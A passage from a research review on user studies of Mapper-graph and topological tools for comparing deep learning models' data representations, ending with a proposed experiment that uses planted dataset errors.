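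Even a reliable graph is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it, and little research has examined whether they do. *TopoAlign* (2026) introduces a tool that shows which regions of two Mapper graphs correspond, so that people can compare how models represent data. Four doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher tried it. All worked on deep learning, but none had used Mapper graphs. After a 15-minute tutorial, they explored the graphs for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions.

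All five participants found the layout effective for spotting corresponding regions. One found some controls less useful and wanted to search for something specific, such as "people in motion". The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the participants' conclusions were correct. The expert evaluations of Solunke and colleagues' tool and of *Explainable Mapper* have the same limitation.

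User studies of scatter plots made with t-SNE or UMAP are also relatively rare, according to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), which calls for larger studies in which participants have specific goals. Mapper and GTDA therefore have no well-established level of performance to beat.

No published study seems to have tested whether people find more of a model's errors with a topological graph than with simpler tools. Researchers could test this by planting known problems in a dataset, such as a group of wrong labels or a background that misleads the model. They would randomly assign participants to use either a Reeb network or a UMAP plot with a list of predictions sorted by model uncertainty. They would then count how many planted problems each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. Varying the network's settings between participants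 would also show whether the analyst's choices change what people conclude.
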